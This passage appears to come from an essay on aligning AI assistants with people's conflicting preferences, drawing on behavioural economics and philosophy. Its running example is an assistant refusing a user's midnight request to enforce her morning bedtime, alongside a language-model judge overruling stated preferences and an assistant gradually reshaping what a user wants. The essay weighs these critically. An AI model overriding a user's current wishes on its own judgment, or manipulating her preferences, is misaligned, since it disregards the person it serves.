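Suppose that three labels favour the wrong answer and one favours the right answer. With λ fixed at 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Fixing λ at 0.5 instead doubles that difference, and the wrong answer still scores higher. But if λ is 0.1 for each of the three wrong labels and 0.9 for the right one, the wrong labels initially affect the scores with a combined weight of 0.3, against 0.9 for the right label, and the right answer scores higher.

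The table shows how often the trained language model gave the correct answer on 2,900 test questions. Before any of this training, it was right 42.4 percent of the time.

| Wrong labels for each correct one | Fixed λ | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These are large improvements, but no annotators took part. Horter and colleagues created the wrong labels themselves, using questions with known answers, and also used known answers to choose θ and k. The gains depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each type of bias. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed λ when the judge's accuracy was above 85 percent, but there was almost no gain when it was close to guessing.

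The method addresses biases that are mistakes. People who get the Linda problem wrong, or who say that the ball costs 10 cents, wanted the right answer. But when a user rates comments on her business plan, no answer key can show whether her liking for praise is a bias or a preference. The language model acting as judge would have to decide, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting it overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

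### Slower judgments and written reasons

Wu recommends that annotators settle on explicit criteria before they choose, but did not test this. Asking for reasons afterwards is different because it lets people justify a choice without reconsidering it. People in Lai and colleagues' study wrote a reason for every choice and still misjudged what had influenced them. The study can't show whether writing reasons improved their choices, because it had no comparison group that chose without giving reasons.

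Of the remedies with results reported here, only delayed ratings were compared with later judgments by the people concerned, and those judgments relied on new information. The weighting method was compared with correct answers, which tests accuracy rather than what people would endorse on reflection.

A fair test of slower judgments would randomly assign people to rate the same answers quickly, slowly or with written criteria. It would also need a separate measure of reflective preference, because defining the slow rating as the reflective one would guarantee the result. Researchers could ask everyone a week later, without giving them new facts, which answer they would want the assistant to give next time.

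## Whether System 2's preferences are the true ones

A developer who asked people a week later which answer they wanted would still need a reason to follow the later judgment over the first. In most two-system models, including those of Peysakhovich and of Kleinberg and colleagues, System 2's preferences are the person's own by assumption.

The assumption matters most when a person gives an AI system conflicting instructions. Suppose a user asks an assistant in the morning to enforce a midnight bedtime, then at midnight asks it to play another episode. If the morning request expressed her System 2 preferences, and those are her true ones, the assistant should refuse to play it.

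### The argument for the long-run self

The usual argument is that people regret impulsive choices, sometimes pay to prevent them, and consider more information when they deliberate, so the long-run self's preferences are the person's own.

The argument is most persuasive when all the evidence comes from the same person. Regret alone might be hindsight, and a single request for a bedtime might be a passing resolution. But suppose the user asks for the bedtime every morning, breaks it most nights and regrets it the next day, although she has learned nothing new since midnight. She holds one view for most of the day and another for an hour or so. Siding with the long-run self need not mean ignoring tonight's pleasure, because Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self values it too.

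The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a reason that does not depend on how long each view lasts. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt holds that this addict takes the drug against his own will. A willing addict has the same craving and may take the drug just as often, but he is content to act on it. By the same reasoning, a user who wishes at midnight that she didn't want the episode already rejects that desire, and an assistant that refused to play it would be acting in line with her second-order desire.

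Frankfurt's theory supports whichever desire the person sides with, which need not be the more patient one. The consumers Kivetz and Simonson studied, for example, wanted help to indulge themselves. Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), asked why a second-order desire should count as what a person really wants, since it is only another desire, and she might have a third-order desire to be rid of it. Frankfurt had held that she can end this series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to one side. But in the morning the user may commit herself to sleep, and at midnight she may commit herself just as decisively to the episode.

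### Regret, commitment and information

People also regret restraint. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006) found that regret at having chosen work over pleasure grew with time. Guilt about indulgence faded, while the feeling of having missed out grew. Someone who looks back on a year of early nights may therefore judge it differently after a decade than after a week.

The next morning is not a neutral time to judge the episode, because the person is still tired but the pleasure is over. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that people can't choose their own pasts, so their choices can't reveal how much they now care about past pleasures. Someone who gives those pleasures too little weight will regret every late night, including the ones that were worth it.

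Paying to prevent a choice looks like stronger evidence than regret, though few people in the experiments paid much. Bernheim and Rangel also describe a logical problem. In the morning the user would rather sleep that night, but at midnight she would rather watch the episode. If an observer lets her choose which of these choices should count, she has to answer in the morning or earlier, when she is at least as far from the temptation as she was when she chose sleep. Some people think distance improves judgment, while others think a person can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that an observer can't settle this from choices alone, and that adding choices about which choices should count only raises the same question again.

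Deliberation often uses more information. In the morning, the user can think calmly about tomorrow's meetings. But at midnight she knows things she could only guess at breakfast, such as how tired she is, or that her sister has just arrived in tears and wants company. She may also have made the morning request in two seconds on her way out. And people can deliberate to defend a choice, like the annotators who gave sincere reasons for answers they had not chosen.

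So the premises support the morning request only when the user knew in the morning everything that matters at midnight and still holds the same view after the pleasure and the tiredness have passed.

### Whether the two selves agree about pleasure

If an assistant sides with System 2, what it ignores depends on the model. Suppose the episode gives the user 4 units of pleasure tonight and makes her worse off by 6 tomorrow. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, both selves value tonight's pleasure at 4, but only the long-run self counts tomorrow's loss, for a total of −2. An assistant that favours the long-run self therefore still counts tonight's pleasure, and also counts the loss to the same person tomorrow.

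Peysakhovich's two systems have separate reward functions, so an observer might infer that the episode is worth 4 to System 1 and −2 to System 2. But the observer can't tell from her choices whether the −2 already includes the pleasure of watching. If it does, the episode is bad for her. If it leaves the pleasure out because, on reflection, she thinks television is a waste of time, then counting the pleasure would bring the total to 2.

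Treating System 2's reward as a person's welfare assumes that her enjoyment has no value unless she approves of it on reflection. Some people believe this, but it is a view about what makes a life go well, and inverse reinforcement learning cannot establish it.

### When impulse is wiser than judgment

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up in a slave-owning society and believes he is wronging Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off to do it, but when two armed men ask him who is on the raft, he finds he can't. He lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak.

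Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's considered judgment was terrible, and his feelings stopped him from acting on it. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles, though he did not conclude that feelings should always override them. Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). In her view, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself during their time together, and he acts in response to that fact rather than on blind feeling, although he never puts it into words.

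An observer with a two-system model would see Huck deliberately plan to turn Jim in and then suddenly fail to do it. An assistant that took System 2's preferences as Huck's true ones would have helped him hand Jim over.

Huck's case concerns right and wrong more than what is good for Huck. Arpaly's *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000) gives another example, closer to ordinary preferences. Emily has always believed that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she is restless and unhappy, and she eventually leaves on an impulse that she considers irrational. Her feelings may have been a response to good evidence that the programme did not suit her, evidence she had overlooked when she thought about it.

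### Are people more generous on impulse?

These cases may not be unusual. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that impulses often serve other people's interests too. In several of their experiments, four people each decided how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each dollar contributed brought the group 2 dollars but returned only 50 cents to the giver, so a selfish player would give nothing. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds.

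In 2017, a team from 21 laboratories published a preregistered replication of one of these experiments. The table shows how much more of their money people gave under time pressure, in percentage points.

| People included in the comparison | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |

About two thirds of the people under time pressure in the replication missed the deadline. Excluding them undoes the random assignment, because people who decide quickly may differ from slower people in other ways. For example, if cooperative people find the decision easier, they will be more likely to meet the deadline. Including everyone avoids this problem and shows no effect, but because so many people missed the deadline, this comparison is a weak test of what happens when people decide fast.

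Reviews of the wider research also disagree. Rand (2016) combined 67 studies and found that people cooperated more when experimenters encouraged intuition, at least where cooperating could not benefit them later. In his 2019 review, he found only a small effect. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments and found an overall effect, but no reliable effect without the six in which experimenters had prompted people to rely on emotion. Those prompts may have hinted at the answer the experimenters hoped for.

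The evidence does not establish that people are generous on impulse and selfish on reflection. If System 1 produced only temptation, people with less time to think should have given noticeably less, but the experiments don't show that either.

### Preference purification

A defender of System 2 can reply that Huck and Emily had not reflected enough. With more time and better information, Huck would have rejected slavery and Emily would have seen that she was in the wrong field. This may be true, but it redefines a person's true preferences as those she would have if she reasoned perfectly, and her plans in the morning may not reveal those preferences.

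*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a similar approach taken by many behavioural economists. When a person's choices are inconsistent, these economists treat some of the choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without them, and judge her welfare by the result. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

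Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They doubt that correcting the faults would always leave a definite preference. In one experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to sell it, while people who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

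Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that choices made in advance reveal a single System 2 ranking. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, people were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch. Even a week ahead, their choices depended on how they felt when choosing. The bedtime the user asks for could vary in the same way. She might ask for half past ten after a bad night and midnight after a good one, and it isn't obvious which she really wants.

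Infante and colleagues also describe an imaginary cafeteria customer, Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who is like Joe except that his attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control have no limits. SuperReasoner knows how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose that these facts, together with everything he cares about, do not determine which is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever is displayed more prominently, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If rationality required him to rank the two anyway, he might have to pick a ranking arbitrarily, and it would be odd to call that ranking Joe's true preference.

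The statistician Leonard Savage described correcting his preferences. At first he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000, and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Holding both preferences violates his own theory of rational choice.

Savage then imagined the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets. In each pair, the options differed only if one of the first 11 tickets came up, and in that case he was choosing between a sure 500,000 dollars and ten chances in 11 of 2.5 million. He preferred the sure money, so he reversed his second preference and concluded that he had corrected an error. Someone else could have made their preferences consistent by reversing the first one instead. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think Savage's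 reflections led to the one correct answer, and he may have been forming a preference rather than discovering one he already had.

Infante and colleagues argue that dual-process theory gives no reason to expect the rational agent inside the shell to be System 2. System 1 evolved first, so it should be able to produce reasonably coherent behaviour by itself. System 2 came later, and Kahneman describes it as helping when System 1 runs into difficulty. System 2 may not always be able to make decisions on its own.

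Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. He argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without positing an inner rational agent. This seems promising for a user whose plans and values all favour sleep, since only the midnight request conflicts with them. It is less helpful for Joe, whose attitudes may fit either dessert equally well.

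Infante and colleagues concede that a two-system model is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. A user who sets a bedtime every day and keeps breaking it is more like that drug user than like Joe. They also accept what they call regularisation, which means making inconsistent data fit a simple model without claiming to have found the person's real preferences. On this basis, an assistant could enforce morning requests as a workable rule, but it would have no grounds for telling the user at midnight that she doesn't really want the episode.

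### Respecting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel avoid relying on hidden preferences. Under their criterion, published in 2009, option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. An option counts as the same whatever the time of day and however someone presents it. If her choices conflict, the criterion does not rank the options. Bernheim has since argued that the main alternatives, inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly, both face serious conceptual difficulties.

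The criterion can never rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available, but she has to choose one.

The user chooses sleep in the morning and the episode at midnight, so neither is better under this criterion, and the assistant may choose either. One might expect a large enough benefit from sleep to change this. The table gives an example with three periods (morning, midnight and the next day), a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1.

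| | Utility at midnight | Utility the next day | Value seen in the morning | Value seen at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another episode | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Sleep | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Bernheim and Rangel prove that, for present-biased people, sleep is unambiguously better only if its value, with β applied again for every period of delay, exceeds the episode's morning value of 4. The benefit of sleep comes two periods after the morning, so its value is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, and sleep fails the test. The episode fails the corresponding test too, because its value is 3.5 and the morning value of sleep is 5. Sleep would pass only if it were worth more than 16 the next day. If it were worth more than 14, the user would go to bed at midnight without help, so the criterion favours sleep only when she doesn't need a bedtime rule.

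The criterion can rank more options if one leaves out choices based on a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way and step in front of traffic, from which nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. If the user believed it was only ten o'clock, the assistant could disregard her request for another episode. If she set the bedtime because of an early meeting that has since been cancelled, it could disregard the bedtime. Temptation alone is not a misunderstanding, although Bernheim and Rangel argue that cues can make an addict's brain misjudge what a drug will bring. An assistant would need comparable evidence about television before treating every midnight request as a mistake.

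They also consider counting only plans that a person fixes completely at a single moment, not those she makes in stages. This restriction comes closer to justifying the long-run self. If she can shift spending freely between dates, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the start. That plan discounts everything after the first period by the same β, so if the first period is short, it is close to O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run standard. The result does not extend to the bedtime choice, because both options leave the morning unchanged. The user can therefore fix the rest of her plan at midnight as well as at breakfast, and the two plans still conflict.

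### Leaving the option open or asking the user

In 2004, Sugden proposed judging arrangements by what people are free to choose, even if their choices are inconsistent. Read strictly, this opportunity criterion implies that the assistant should play the episode, because a user who can choose between bed and television has more opportunity than one who can only go to bed. Infante and colleagues suggest that such a standard is more natural if we think of officials as working for citizens, who may want officials to respect their choices even when those choices depend on context.

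An assistant also works for its user, but this user has given it two conflicting instructions. The criterion does not clearly settle which to follow, because the ability to commit oneself in advance might count as an opportunity too. If it does, an assistant that refuses to enforce any bedtime takes away an option she wanted in the morning.

The assistant could ask her, and the experiment on ideal preferences suggests that her answer would be worth having. But her answer will depend on when it asks, since she will favour the episode over sleep at midnight and the reverse at breakfast. It would be more useful to ask her in the morning how to handle midnight requests. She might want the assistant to refuse, to wait ten minutes before playing anything, or to make an exception when she has a guest.

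Her answer would give the assistant permission to refuse, though it would not show that her morning preferences are the true ones. Permission also makes enforcement less paternalistic, where paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A company that imposed a bedtime on everyone would be paternalistic even if it picked the hour most users would choose on reflection.

People can have good reasons to withdraw their permission, so the rule should be easier to cancel when a refusal could do more harm. For a television series, a ten-minute delay might be enough, because a craving may pass in that time, while a considered change of mind probably won't.

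### Preferences that people construct

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion starts from choices people already make. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) look instead at how people arrive at a choice. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their three-stage model, a person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and finally decides.

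The user might judge the episode by how much she would enjoy it, and sleep by its effects on her health and her patience with her children. She may be unable to weigh these against each other. In that case neither option is better, but they are not equally good either, and assigning each a single utility number would misrepresent her preferences.

On this account, the assistant needs to know why she asked for a bedtime. If she had an exam the next day and the university has postponed it, her reason no longer applies, but if she wants to stop snapping at her children, her reason still applies at midnight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also treat decisions people make after longer deliberation as stronger evidence, so a bedtime she has thought about for weeks would count for more than one she set while distracted.

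"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, not its user's preferences, and that everyone with a stake should help agree on those standards. A good human assistant would probably remind the user of her morning request, ask whether anything had changed and accept a reasonable answer. An AI assistant could do the same without deciding which of her preferences were true, but people may disagree about how hard it should press her.

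The assistant's response may also change what she wants later. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, stress that AI systems help form the preferences they serve. A user may stop caring about her bedtime if her assistant gives in every night, or come to depend on the assistant if it always enforces her bedtime. Kanwal and Tran describe layers of preference, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. They consider it unclear which layer should have authority, so they propose limits on how an AI system may change a person.

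One limit, inner coherence, caps how much the layers can disagree over time. Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures of this disagreement, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It can range from 0, when two layers would produce the same choices, to 1, when they would never produce the same one. The table uses illustrative numbers for two of the user's layers.

| | Chance of choosing the episode from wants alone | Chance from values alone | Disagreement |
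|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| The episode becomes less tempting | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| She comes to care less about sleep | 90% | 50% | 0.15 |

The measure improves by the same amount whether the assistant helps her resist or persuades her that sleep matters less. A limit on disagreement therefore doesn't settle which layer should change.

Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person still approve of what happened, judged by her preferences at the end of the period. Like the argument from regret, this relies on her later judgment, which the assistant may also have influenced. The assistant could meet the requirement by turning her into someone who is glad she stayed up. Kanwal and Tran want additional limits on manipulation, which would help if people could agree on what counts as manipulation. Reminding her at midnight of her own reasons for going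 to bed seems acceptable on almost any view, but gradually talking her out of them is much harder to defend, even if she is later grateful for it.
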